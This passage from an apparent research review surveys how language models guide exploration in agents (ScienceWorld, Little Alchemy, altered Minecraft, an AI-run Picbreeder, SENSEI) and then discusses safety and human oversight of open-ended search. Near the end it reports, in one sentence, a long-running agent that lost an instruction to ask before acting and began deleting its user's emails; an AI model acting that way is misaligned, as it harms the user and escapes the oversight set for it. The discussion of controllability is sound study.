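The same caution applies to a case from ScienceWorld, a text world where an agent carries out elementary-school science experiments. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, describe an agent that must turn on a red light bulb. Its instructions are to focus on the bulb first, but there is no red bulb in the room. The agent tries to focus on it anyway, fails, and does the same in later attempts without looking in another room. Common sense would have helped here, since most people would look for the bulb elsewhere.

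Liu and colleagues had the model write a short tip after each attempt, such as that it had not found the bulb in the kitchen. Later attempts could use up to ten of these tips, and training then taught the model to perform just as well without them. The agent also earned a novelty reward of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of similar states it had encountered before. On the task of powering an electrical component, the average score rose from 15.1 out of 100 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 94.3. Across all the tasks, it rose from 33.2 to 75.9.

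In Little Alchemy 2, common sense is a good guide, almost by design. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two things at a time to make new ones, up to a total of 720. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (1.3%) work, and these mostly follow from what the words mean. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared language models with records from 29,493 human players. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 things on average, GPT-4o discovered 35, and two Llama models discovered 25 and 9. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, discovered 177, while DeepSeek-R1, a similar model, came close to the human average.

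People considered how many further elements a new one might lead to. "Human", for instance, leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. Most models instead favoured elements they had rarely used, and o1 did both. Telling GPT-4o to think ahead and avoid repeats raised its total to only 43, not a significant improvement. o1's result shows how far a model that knows ordinary meanings well can outdo people where those meanings hold, although the game's recipes are easy to find online and o1 may have seen them.

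An agent can also notice something useful and not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in language-model agents' working environments. On a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of those runs. On tasks in simulated apps, agents saw documentation saying that a command returned the full solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some models may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating, so the figures could overstate how often agents overlook a surprise. Ye and colleagues' task-trained agents also explored poorly. When the researchers trained other models partly on runs that rewarded only discovery, those models did better on ordinary tasks as well.

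### Minecraft with altered recipes

Two studies changed the rules of a familiar game so that a language model's knowledge of it became false. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) tested two agents, Voyager and their own, also called ADAM, in ordinary Minecraft and in a version with different crafting recipes. Voyager's language model chooses its own goals, aiming to discover as many different things as possible, and writes the code to carry them out. ADAM has a language model guess what an action requires, then checks the guess by removing one item at a time. Both agents used GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the average number of steps to each item and the number of successful runs out of three.

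| Item | Voyager, ordinary | Voyager, altered | ADAM, ordinary | ADAM, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 (3) | 95 (2) | 23 (3) | 28 (3) |
| Stone tool | 10 (3) | 152 (2) | 33 (3) | 52 (3) |
| Iron tool | 27 (3) | never (0) | 53 (3) | 94 (3) |
| Diamond | 113 (2) | never (0) | 68 (3) | 109 (2) |

Voyager's knowledge made it about three times as fast as ADAM at first in the ordinary game, but about a third as fast in the altered one. ADAM also slowed down, though far less, so the new recipes may have been harder in themselves. The comparison is rough because each agent had only three runs, and because Voyager's game still gave error messages that may have quoted the old recipes, so false feedback could have misled it as well as false expectations. Voyager's language model also writes the actions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure came from choosing the wrong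 goals.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, used a text version of the game in which every valid step succeeds, which removed the problem of carrying out actions. They measured how many of 67 recipes an agent had right after 3,000 steps. An agent that could not correct the language model's first guesses had 46% right under the ordinary rules and 11% when the researchers altered both the ingredients and the actions. Their own system, XENON, had 97% right in both cases.

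XENON corrects the language model's mistakes by tracking results, not by asking the model to revise its answers. It counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded or failed for each item, and stops offering an action that keeps failing. Once all three have failed, it treats the list of ingredients as wrong and replaces it with the ingredients of similar items it has already made. When Lee and colleagues left the ingredients to the language model, which was shown its failures and could revise its answer, accuracy was 57% under the ordinary rules and 29% under the altered ones. When they left only the actions to it, accuracy fell from 93% to 12%. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a larger one might correct itself more readily. XENON also judges similarity by the items' names, so the method still relies on some human knowledge.

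### When the model only gives advice

Exploration collapse in the form that Chen and colleagues describe cannot happen in ELLM or OMNI, because training changes the learner, a separate network, and leaves the language model unchanged. The learner may settle into a few habits, but this does not narrow the range of the language model's suggestions.

A separate learner also gives some protection against bad suggestions, since an impossible goal earns no reward in ELLM and gets little practice in OMNI. Voyager has no separate learner, so it has to use its own steps attempting such a goal.

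ELLM's adviser also gets less feedback than a model that acts. The agents in ScienceWorld and Minecraft at least received information about their failures, even if they used it poorly. ELLM's prompt includes no record of what has failed, so nothing in it would lead the model to stop suggesting the same useless goal. Adding that record would be easy, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a small model, at least, might not change its suggestions enough.

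*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) describes an earlier adviser design in which such an error can last. A language model predicts which Minecraft items depend on which, and a separate reinforcement learner uses the predictions to decide what to try for next. The learner confirms or corrects a prediction when it obtains the item, so an error that keeps it from ever obtaining the item is never corrected. Lee and colleagues tested an adapted version of this system, and it too got fewer recipes right as they altered more of the rules.

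Sancaktar and colleagues' agent learns to predict how interesting a state will be, so it can judge states the original model never rated. This helps in a familiar world, but where common sense misleads, the agent would extend the original model's mistakes to new states.

### The same learner in a scrambled world

No published study seems to have trained a learner like ELLM's or OMNI's in both a normal world and one where the meanings are scrambled. Yu and Lu's test of Voyager comes closest. The experiment would be fairly easy to run with ELLM. Its language model gets information about Crafter only through captions, so researchers could change the words without changing the game.

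One group of agents would train with the ordinary captions. A second group would get captions with invented words in place of object names, much as plain blocks replaced the pictures in Dubey and colleagues' game. (Invented words made little difference to language models' choices in the potion game, but those models were choosing for themselves.) A third group would get captions with the names swapped, so a tree might be labelled "water" and lava "grass". The images and rules would be the same for every group, so an agent that used no captions could not tell the versions apart. Any difference between the groups would therefore come from the advice.

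Agents guided by learning progress alone would provide the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they unlock 3 achievements, while guided agents unlock 6 with ordinary names and 2 with swapped ones. The prior then adds three achievements in ordinary worlds and loses one in swapped worlds, so it helps on average if more than a quarter of the worlds are ordinary. ELLM's loss might well be small, because many of its suggestions would become impossible, like drinking from a tree. Swaps that make a harmful goal sound sensible, such as stepping onto something dangerous that is now called "grass", would be more serious.

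Swapping names, such as labeling lava as grass, is artificial because real environments rarely mislabel objects this way. A more realistic test would keep the names and change the rules, as in the altered Minecraft. This is closer to the position of a scientist working with an unfamiliar material. The unguided agents would then have to train under both sets of rules, to check whether the new rules are harder. For Sancaktar and colleagues' method, which evaluates images, researchers could change the appearance of objects instead.

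Renaming the objects in Crafter would probably make little difference to OMNI, because its language model mostly recognises repeats there, which it could do whatever the objects are called. To mislead it, the rules would have to make quantity matter, for example by letting an agent build a new tool only after collecting a seventh piece of wood.

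## Whether model-guided search narrows over a long run, and what widens it

Even where common sense is a good guide, a search can narrow if the model keeps favouring the same few things. Each round of an open-ended search builds on the last, so a preference that does no harm in one round can leave the archive full of similar items after a thousand. OMNI-EPIC's longest run produced only about 200 tasks, too few to show whether this happens. The best evidence comes from a larger experiment with pictures, in which language models did a job that people had once done on a public website.

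### Breeding pictures with no target

The website was Picbreeder, where Stanley's racing car emerged from an alien face. Visitors started from random pictures or from one that somebody else had published, and bred from their favourites until something seemed worth publishing. *Picbreeder*, the paper that introduced it, calls the ability to continue other people's pictures the site's most important feature. It meant that no single user had to breed a car from a random blob. *The Picbreeder Experiment* (Stanley, 2014) reports over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 pictures after seven years.

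A small neural network draws each picture. For every point, it takes the horizontal position $x$, the vertical position $y$ and the distance from the centre $r$, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. If the brightness were $\sin(10r)$, for example, the picture would be concentric rings. A mutation that changed this to $\sin(10r + 5x)$ would stretch the rings and shift them to one side. Mutations can also add nodes and connections, so pictures can become more complicated over generations. Visitors had little control over what a mutation would do, and many of the best pictures were accidents that someone noticed.

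### Models in place of people

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, which take images as well as text (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). The default model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the start of each session, the model saw 100 pictures from the archive, 20 from each of five groups: top-rated, best recent, most often continued in earlier sessions, latest, and random. It continued one of these or started afresh, chose parents for 20 generations, and then published one picture with a title. After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model rated a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each version with six random seeds.

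Semantic recall, one of the four measures used to compare the archives, is based on the names of 1,824 everyday objects. An embedding model turns the names and each archive's pictures into vectors in the same space, and the score reflects how close each name is to the nearest picture. To score well, an archive needs recognisable pictures of many different things.

Visual coverage measures how far the pictures spread out. The researchers choose 100 representatives $C$ from the archive $X$, each time adding the picture furthest from those they already have. The score is the radius that circles around the representatives need in order to take in every picture:

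$$\rho = \max_{x \in X}\ \min_{c \in C}\ d(x, c).$$

For example, four pictures lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the two representatives are those at 0 and 10. The radius is 2, the distance from the picture at 2 to the representative at 0. Adding fifty near-copies between 0 and 2 would leave the radius unchanged, but adding a single unusual picture at 5 would raise it to 5.

Semantic coverage is the same calculation applied to captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro describes each picture in a sentence, and another model turns the sentences into vectors. Tree balance is measured on the family tree of published pictures. It is high if descendants divide evenly among the branches and low if most of them trace back through a few pictures.

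| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The differences look tiny, so it helps to express the default model's scores as a share of the gap between random choice and people. The model covered roughly three-quarters of that gap on semantic recall, about a tenth on semantic coverage, and almost none on visual coverage. It could make recognisable pictures, but its archive was hardly more varied than one produced by random choice.

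Random choice has the best tree balance because it continues every picture about equally often, including the meaningless ones, so balance alone doesn't make a search good. People's tree was also far from even, as expected if good pictures attract more followers. A low balance score is informative only when coverage is also low. Together, they suggest that the search kept returning to the same pictures without getting much out of them.

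The agents' prompt complicates the comparison. It told them that their goal was to evolve images resembling familiar real-world objects, although Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, describes them as having no target image and no explicit definition of progress. This instruction added a human-interest prior to whatever taste the model already had. It may explain part of the result, since semantic recall rewards pictures of familiar objects and coverage does not. The experiment would be easy to repeat without that instruction.

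### The same few favourites

An archive never loses pictures, so its coverage can hardly fall. Narrowing appears instead as new pictures that add nothing to the old ones. The default runs produced many of these, including dozens of trivial variations on single forms, particularly forms that looked like foxes and fishbones. In early trials, Earle and colleagues let the agents decide when to publish. The agents published almost every small change to a picture they liked, even after being warned not to, so the researchers fixed the length of sessions in the final experiment.

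In another version, the model could see the last ten steps of its session. Several of these runs produced large numbers of near-photographic images of soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues' companion page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), replays a run in which every image on the top-rated list was a can lid with a perfect score of 5.00.

Such a list sustains itself because every copy of the model has the same preferences. Sixty of the 100 pictures at the start of a session are there because earlier copies rated them highly or chose to continue them, and the next copy picks from them again. The original website displayed similar categories, so people faced this loop as well, but their preferences varied much more than the model's do. Earle and colleagues mention one prolific user who kept to clean, minimal shapes while others bred insects or faces.

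The family trees of two similar cars, one bred by people and one by a model, show the difference in style. The published ancestors of the first include a face, an eye and a frog. The ancestors of the second have titles that run from "Chrome Bird" through "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View" and "Vintage Hood Ornament" to "Chrome Roadster", so nearly every step after the bird was already related to cars. The frog could lead to a car only because the networks that draw them happen to produce similar shapes, and someone judging by meaning would not have kept it as a step toward a car. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how typical either route was.

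Sakana AI thinks people are better than agents at turning a lucky accident into a sustained discovery, because they see that it is worth pursuing, refine it, and then make a larger leap. In its view, agents often notice the accident too but get stuck on it. The car and the tree balance both fit this interpretation, but no part of the experiment tests noticing, refining and moving beyond an accident separately.

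Results depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and tended to keep returning to mushroom-like shapes. The smaller Gemini models drifted towards dense, flickering patterns, and two Qwen models produced little else. Assigning a Gemini model at random to each agent gave lower semantic recall than using 2.5 Pro throughout. Gemini 3 Pro's result counts against assuming that the problem will go away as models improve, though it is only one case and none of these models is current.

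Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the model that came closest to people in the potion game, which has six fixed goals. Picbreeder has no limit on possible goals, and nothing tells the player that a theme is finished. A model can evidently switch sensibly among goals it has been given and still repeat itself when it has to find its own.

The narrower search may also have affected the networks that draw the pictures. Earle and colleagues took a model-bred network that drew a skull and changed its weights one at a time, repeating a test that earlier researchers had run on a human-bred skull from the original website. In the human-bred network, some weights controlled a single feature, such as opening the mouth or closing an eye. In the model-bred network, most changes distorted the skull smoothly and left it still recognizable, but no weight controlled a single feature as clearly. In a third network,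 which ordinary training had fitted directly to the picture, the same changes broke up the image. A network whose weights control separate features is probably a better starting point for further search, because its mutations are more likely to change the picture in meaningful ways. But the comparison used only one skull per method, and the model-bred skull was cruder to start with.

### Randomness, memory and personas

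Earle and colleagues tried three remedies, one at a time. They replaced some of the model's selections with random ones, varied how much of the session they showed the model (by default, the current step and the one before it), and gave the agents different personalities.

| Change to the default | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
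| All selections random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Ten steps of memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Whole session, plus a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personas | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

Random selection is the remedy that needs the least compute, since each random choice saves a call to the model. When one selection in four was random, the search recovered over a third of the missing visual coverage and more than half of the missing semantic coverage, with no loss of recall. But the pictures were less sharp, and tree balance barely changed. The model still chose which picture to continue at the start of each session, and it kept favouring the same ones. The resulting pictures looked more varied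 but were still closely related by descent.

When every selection within a session was random, the model could influence the search only by choosing where to start, what to publish and how to rate it. Some recognisable forms still appeared. This suggests that designers can give a search some direction with occasional model judgements and leave the other choices random. OMNI-EPIC uses its model at every step, and nobody seems to have tried limiting it to occasional judgements.

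More memory did not reliably widen the search. Without memory, the agents published the same picture over and over. One step of memory fixed the worst of this repetition, but two steps did worse than one, and ten did worse still. Earle and colleagues suspect that a long record of its own choices leads the model to agree with its earlier choices. Coverage recovered when the model had the whole session in memory, but the prompt in that version also told it not to publish anything redundant or boring and to explain how its picture differed from the others. The recovery may therefore be due more to these instructions than to the memory. The pictures also became more abstract and harder to recognise.

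Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,000 short character traits to serve as personas, and the system drew one at random for each session. One agent is looking for the exact yellow of a lemon rind, another behaves like a bored teenager trying to break the system, and a third restarts often because it has a short attention span. With only ten traits, visual coverage fell slightly. Each agent kept to its own small part of the archive, and one whose trait was a liking for the dry red of terracotta published a long series of plain reddish squares.

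A thousand traits worked much better, giving the widest coverage of any version and matching people on semantic coverage. Earle and colleagues think friction may be the reason. If the personas published equally often and the opening 100 pictures were an even sample, each of ten personas would find about ten of its own pictures there. With a thousand personas, each would find one of its own in only about one session in ten, so it would usually have to build on a picture made to another taste. Visitors to the original site had to do much the same.

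One reason to discount the match with people is that dense black-and-white patterns with no recognisable subject made up 10 to 20% of the archive but were rare in the other versions. An agent told to look for jealousy, or for the look of bad television reception, can find it in almost any texture. Gemini 2.5 Pro both chooses the pictures and captions them, and it may describe each meaningless pattern differently, which would raise semantic coverage. The researchers suggest captioning each picture several times to see whether the descriptions are stable. Removing the patterns and recalculating the score would be simpler.

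The other reason is the length of the runs. With 1,000 personas and 2,000 sessions, each persona played only about twice, too few times to settle into one part of the archive. With ten personas, each played about 200 sessions and did settle. In a longer run, each of the 1,000 might also settle into its own part, in which case personas only delay the narrowing. With 100 personas, about 20 sessions each still produced most of the gain in visual coverage, which is mildly encouraging.

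All three remedies add variety from outside the search. None of them uses anything found during the search, because a Picbreeder agent does not learn and every session begins with a fresh copy of the same model. An agent that learns from its own actions has another source of variety in what it cannot yet predict.

### SENSEI: start with human interest, then follow uncertainty

SENSEI is the most developed version of the mixed view, in which a human prior starts the search and experience then guides it. Sancaktar and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem, since an agent cannot know that something is interesting until it has tried it.

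The method begins with exploration that uses no human prior. An agent called Plan2Explore seeks out whatever it predicts poorly, and the system stores the images it sees. GPT-4 then compares these images in pairs, and a small network learns interest scores from those comparisons, as in Motif.

While it explores, the agent trains a world model, a network that predicts what its actions will lead to. The world model also learns to predict the interest score. For uncertainty, the agent trains eight extra predictors of the next state and measures how much they disagree. If $\hat z_j^n$ is the $n$-th predictor's forecast for the $j$-th of $J$ numbers describing that state, the uncertainty reward is

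$$r_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \text{Var}_n(\hat z_j^n).$$

Disagreement is a better signal than prediction error for a noisy television. Once all eight predictors have learned that static is unpredictable, they should make nearly the same forecast, so the reward should disappear.

The total reward combines predicted interest $\hat r_{\text{sem}}$ with uncertainty, and the weights depend on where the agent is. In one of the test games they were

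$$r = \begin{cases} 0.3\,\hat r_{\text{sem}} + r_{\text{dis}} & \text{if } \hat r_{\text{sem}} \ge Q \\ \hat r_{\text{sem}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{dis}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Q$ is a moving threshold that only about the top tenth of recent interest scores exceed. Suppose that $Q$ is 0.7. On a bare floor with an interest score of 0.2, an action with an uncertainty of 0.5 earns 0.25 and one with an uncertainty of 0.1 earns 0.21, so the agent has little reason to experiment there. Next to a locked door with a key in hand, where the score is 0.8, the same two actions earn 0.74 and 0.34. (The numbers other than the weights are invented.) Sancaktar and colleagues modelled this switch on Go-Explore.

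Sancaktar and colleagues tested this in MiniHack, a set of small dungeons built from NetHack, and in Robodesk, which simulates a robot arm at a desk with buttons, a drawer, a sliding cabinet, two blocks and a ball. The agent had to find a key in each of two dungeons, then open a door in one and a chest in the other. SENSEI's agents completed both tasks more often than Plan2Explore's, although neither received any reward for doing so. In Robodesk, SENSEI's agents interacted more with most of the objects, while Plan2Explore's mainly stretched the arm.

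A learner that began with SENSEI's world model also mastered both dungeon tasks faster than one that began with Plan2Explore's or from scratch. A standard method without a world model needed more than 20 million steps to solve the door task reliably, about a hundred times as many as SENSEI, according to Sancaktar and colleagues. Sancaktar (2025) reports that in Pokémon Red, SENSEI was the only one of three methods to win the first gym badge within two million steps. SENSEI also received the game's own rewards in that test, so the result is not evidence about exploring without a task.

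The test most relevant to narrowing removed the uncertainty reward and left only the human prior. In the chest dungeon, the agent fetched the key, went to the chest and stayed beside it without opening it. Standing there with the key scored as highly interesting, while opening the chest ended the episode and stopped the reward. In the other dungeon, the agent often picked up the key but did not search the room well enough to find the door. At the desk, it kept to the buttons, the drawer and the nearest block. The prior identified interesting states well, but an agent rewarded by it alone could stay in one of them, and adding the uncertainty reward got it moving again.

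How the two rewards are combined also matters. The researchers tried replacing the switch with six sets of fixed weights in the desk environment, and none did better than SENSEI. When interest had a large weight, the agent went back to the same few objects. Together with Qi and colleagues' results for the mask in Crafter, this suggests that a human prior is most useful early in a run or on the way to somewhere new.

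### What SENSEI leaves uncorrected

In SENSEI, experience adds to the human prior more than it corrects it. Uncertainty can lead the agent to move on from a state that GPT-4 overrated, but it does much less to make the agent explore one that GPT-4 underrated. In the desk experiments, uncertainty had a weight of zero below the threshold, so a surprising discovery in a dull place brought no extra reward. The network that assigns interest scores also stayed fixed during exploration. A fuller version of the mixed view would raise a dull state's score when passing through it turned out to help with later skills.

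The first batch of images can also narrow the search. Plan2Explore often knocked the sliding cabinet and a block while stretching the robot's arm, and agents whose scores came from those images concentrated on the same two objects. When the images came from an explorer that had direct access to the objects' positions, the agents paid more attention to the ball, the drawer and the other block. A hand-written rule replaced GPT-4 as the judge in this comparison, so the difference came from the images. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest collecting new images from the improved agent and having a model compare them, which would let each round of exploration inform the next. OMNI proposes something similar with people as the judges.

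The tests also favour human interest to some degree. The desk prompt listed holding, pushing and stacking objects as interesting and a stretched arm as uninteresting, and the researchers counted how often the agents moved objects. A second version, in which GPT-4 wrote its own description of what would be interesting, did about as well, so the hints were not essential. But an agent that learned something useful with an empty gripper would have got no credit in either version. The desk results also come from only three runs per method.

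The cost is modest. At the prices Sancaktar and colleagues give, labelling 200,000 pairs of desk images from two camera angles costs about $1,200. They discarded the 30% of pairs whose labels differed between the two angles. The agent ran at about three-quarters of Plan2Explore's speed. Running Picbreeder with a model is far more expensive, because the model makes every choice. Earle and colleagues estimate that a run with full memory would cost $10,000 to produce as many pictures as the original website did, and they had spent about $150,000 altogether.

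### What a longer comparison would need

The Picbreeder replication compares 2,000 sessions by a model with one historical archive that people made under looser rules. Every model session lasted 20 generations, while half of the human sessions lasted 11 or fewer and the longest lasted 765. People could also browse further into the archive and had no instructions about familiar objects. A fairer comparison would recruit new participants and give people and models the same instructions and the same freedom to stop. It would also divide the people into several separate groups, because nobody can tell from one human archive how much of its variety was luck.

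The runs would have to reach at least the original's 10,000 pictures, which would cost $60,000 at the estimated price for six runs of each version. The researchers could record how far each new picture is from the nearest earlier one. This distance will fall in any search as the archive fills up, so the results for people serve as the baseline. If the distance falls faster and stays lower for the model, its search is narrowing in a way that people's does not. Human judges who don't know where the pictures came from should decide which ones count, because otherwise a model would be choosing, rating and describing its own work.

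Some obvious versions of the experiment have not been tried. Earle and colleagues call for combining the remedies, and a hundred personas with a quarter of selections made at random would be a natural first test. Novelty search over the same pictures would show how much variety a plain distance measure can produce without a model of interest. Another useful test would let people make just one choice per session, which picture to continue, because the model's bias in that choice persisted despite the random selections.

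Pictures cannot show how much narrowing harms a learner, so the mixed view needs to be tested in a world much larger than a desk or two dungeons. One group of agents would keep the human prior throughout, a second would phase it out during training, a third would refresh it at intervals with new comparisons, and a fourth would follow uncertainty alone. All four groups would be tested on the same goals, including some that the prior rates as dull. If the agents with a fading prior did as well as the others early on and better later, designers would have a reason to treat human interest as a starting point. If the agents with a permanent prior continued to do best, even on the dull goals, narrowing would not have harmed them in that world.

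## Whether discovery should stay within what people find interesting

Suppose a long and fair test showed that a human-interest prior keeps agents from making some real discoveries. A designer might still keep the prior, because an agent that looks for things nobody asked about is harder to supervise. The dispute would then be about what exploration is for, and experiments can settle only part of that.

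### Creativity and control

The safety argument is older than ELLM and OMNI. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman ask whether anyone can control an open-ended search without losing the creativity that makes it useful. Clune and Lehman later worked on OMNI.

One thought experiment compares two societies that want the same new technology. In one, researchers follow any interest they like and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and who hears about the results. The second society would probably make slow progress. The first might succeed, but it might also discover new weapons and tell everyone how to make them. A human-interest prior falls between the two. It directs the agent's work, as the central agency directs its scientists, but it relies on the tastes of many writers instead of a single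 plan.

An open-ended search is difficult to control because the designer influences it indirectly. An engineer can reward a face-recognition program for recognising faces, but the designer of an open-ended search sets up conditions and hopes that something good will come of them. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence, which people used to invent birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of what makes human life worthwhile comes from departing from what selection favours, so they do not assume that a search should always produce agents that want what it rewards.

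Their evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the pest problem they were meant to solve. The three researchers make few firm recommendations, and these analogies would not justify many.

### An observer who can keep up

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* builds a link to people into the definition of open-endedness. An observer watches a system produce a series of artefacts. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts artefact $T$, with an error of $\ell(t, T)$. The series is novel if

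$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)],$$

which means that a harder artefact to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)],$$

which means that seeing more of the series always improves the prediction. As an invented example, a student who has studied ten aircraft designs might have an expected error of 3 for the 20th design and 5 for the 40th. After five more designs, the expected error for the 20th falls to 2. A series that goes on like this is open-ended for that student.

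A television showing static fails the first condition because its later pictures are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. If the television instead keeps switching to random, unrelated channels, it fails the second condition, because the past channels don't help predict the next one.

Neither condition includes the word "interesting". The observer determines what is interesting by choosing which errors to count. If the student counts only errors about the wings, new paint is of no interest. The result also depends on the observer's abilities. A mouse would find aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from them, while an alien expert might understand them all and find nothing new.

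The paper gives people priority over other observers for safety reasons. A superhuman system with a better memory than ours could keep finding its own products learnable long after we had become unable to follow them. By this definition, the system would no longer be open-ended for us, and we could no longer oversee it.

This boundary allows more than a human-interest prior does, because people can learn from things they would never have asked for. AlphaGo, for instance, played moves that professionals thought unlikely, and players then improved by studying them. A designer could let an agent explore goals that look dull at first and require only that people can understand what it finds. The paper still favours language models as guides, because in a field as large as mathematics an undirected system might end up pursuing obscure theorems.

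The definition sets a requirement without specifying how to meet it. It also assumes a single observer, so a discovery that three specialists can follow may count as learnable even if nobody responsible for regulating it can understand it.

### Interesting goals and safe goals

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) explain why early good behaviour is weak evidence about an open-ended system. They write the expected harm of a future artefact $A$ as

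$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t],$$

where $h$ is the harm and $M_t$ is what the observer has learned by time $t$. A thousand artefacts may fall below an acceptable level of risk and the next one exceed it. Since a novel series keeps getting harder to predict, the first thousand may say little about the rest. This applies equally to a system that follows human interest, as long as it keeps producing new things.

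Sheth and colleagues also warn that a model of interestingness like OMNI's may be misaligned with human values. Even a perfect model of what interests people would not identify what is harmful. Many people, including well-meaning specialists, would be interested in a way of making a virus spread faster, so a filter that keeps interesting goals and discards dull ones would keep that goal. It would also discard harmless goals that bore nearly everyone, such as rearranging silverware.

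"Sensible" is a somewhat better test than "interesting", since language models are trained on text in which people avoid lava. But in its main Crafter test, ELLM gave about a third of its rewards for goals that defied common sense. Sensible skills can also lead to bad results, as when Motif's agent used its survival skills to exploit a flaw in the Oracle task.

The prior could still make supervision easier. If an agent pursues familiar goals, people have some idea of what can go wrong and may already have tests for it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the prior in a household robot, but a weaker one for a scientific research system, whose purpose is to find unfamiliar results.

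A designer can also judge harm separately. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe, or limiting how much each artefact may differ from the last so that reviewers can keep up. Such limits would exclude many harmless surprises too. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a more selective test. The experimenter lists some outcomes to reach and others to avoid, and the search must reach the first set without ever trying out a good solution to anything in the second. In a simpler version, novelty search has to find as many robot behaviours as possible without the robot ever driving into a wall.

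That benchmark could test whether limiting exploration to what people find interesting makes it safer. Some agents would use a human-interest prior, some a filter for harm, some both and some neither. If the prior alone reduced the number of harmful outcomes by more than a random restriction of the same size, that would be some evidence that it improves safety. The lists would have to include interesting outcomes that are harmful and dull ones that are safe, because otherwise the test would assume that interesting outcomes are safe.

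Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, so that improving any two must worsen the third. They argue for this but don't measure it, and a better harm filter might improve safety without much reducing speed or novelty. One of their main examples is an agent that lost an instruction to ask before acting and began to delete its user's emails. This shows a danger of long-running agents, but the agent was doing an ordinary task, not exploring.

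### Hypotheses that few scientists could think of

Sourati and Evans (2021) make the opposite case in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*. They question whether an AI that thinks like people is the best investment when tens of millions of scientists and engineers are already at work. They would rather build "alien" systems that suggest what people are likely to miss.

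Sourati and Evans (2023) develop the idea in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*. One example comes from the information scientist Don Swanson. Some papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood, and others showed that fish oil thins blood. Few people were in a position to connect the two findings. Swanson connected them and proposed fish oil as a treatment, which later experiments supported.

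To find such gaps, Sourati and Evans first model where scientists already look. They build a network that links each research paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. A simulated walk starts at a property such as ferroelectricity, moves to a random paper about it, picks a material or an author from that paper, and moves to another paper that shares it. Researchers who study the property are likely to hear about the materials that such walks often reach.

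The method was good at predicting what scientists would do next. From papers published before 2001, it picked 50 materials for each of three energy-related properties. On average, it predicted later discoveries about twice as precisely as a method that used only the text of the papers. For COVID-19, 36% to 38% of the treatments it suggested entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% of those suggested from the text alone.

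Sourati and Evans then turned the method around. They measure how far a material is from a property in the network, $d$, and how plausible the pairing looks from the research literature, $s$. With both on the same scale, a setting $\beta$ between −1 and 1 determines how they combine. The score amounts to

$$(1 - |\beta|)\,s + \beta d.$$

When $\beta$ is 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour what scientists are likely to think of, and positive values favour what they are likely to miss. In an example with invented numbers, a familiar material has a plausibility of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2, while a remote one has 0.7 and 0.9. The familiar material wins by 0.9 to 0.7 when $\beta$ is 0, but the remote one wins by 0.75 to 0.725 when $\beta$ is 0.25. When $\beta$ is 1, plausibility no longer matters, so the method may suggest nonsense.

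As expected, scientists were less likely to publish the suggestions from higher settings of $\beta$, and usually took longer when they did. This alone could mean the suggestions were bad, so Sourati and Evans also scored them with physical theory or known interactions between proteins, which they could do for about 45% of the properties. The scores held up until $\beta$ was nearly 0.4, although by then scientists were much less likely to find the materials. In many cases, moderately alien suggestions scored higher on average than published discoveries. The most consistently promising settings were between 0.2 and 0.3.

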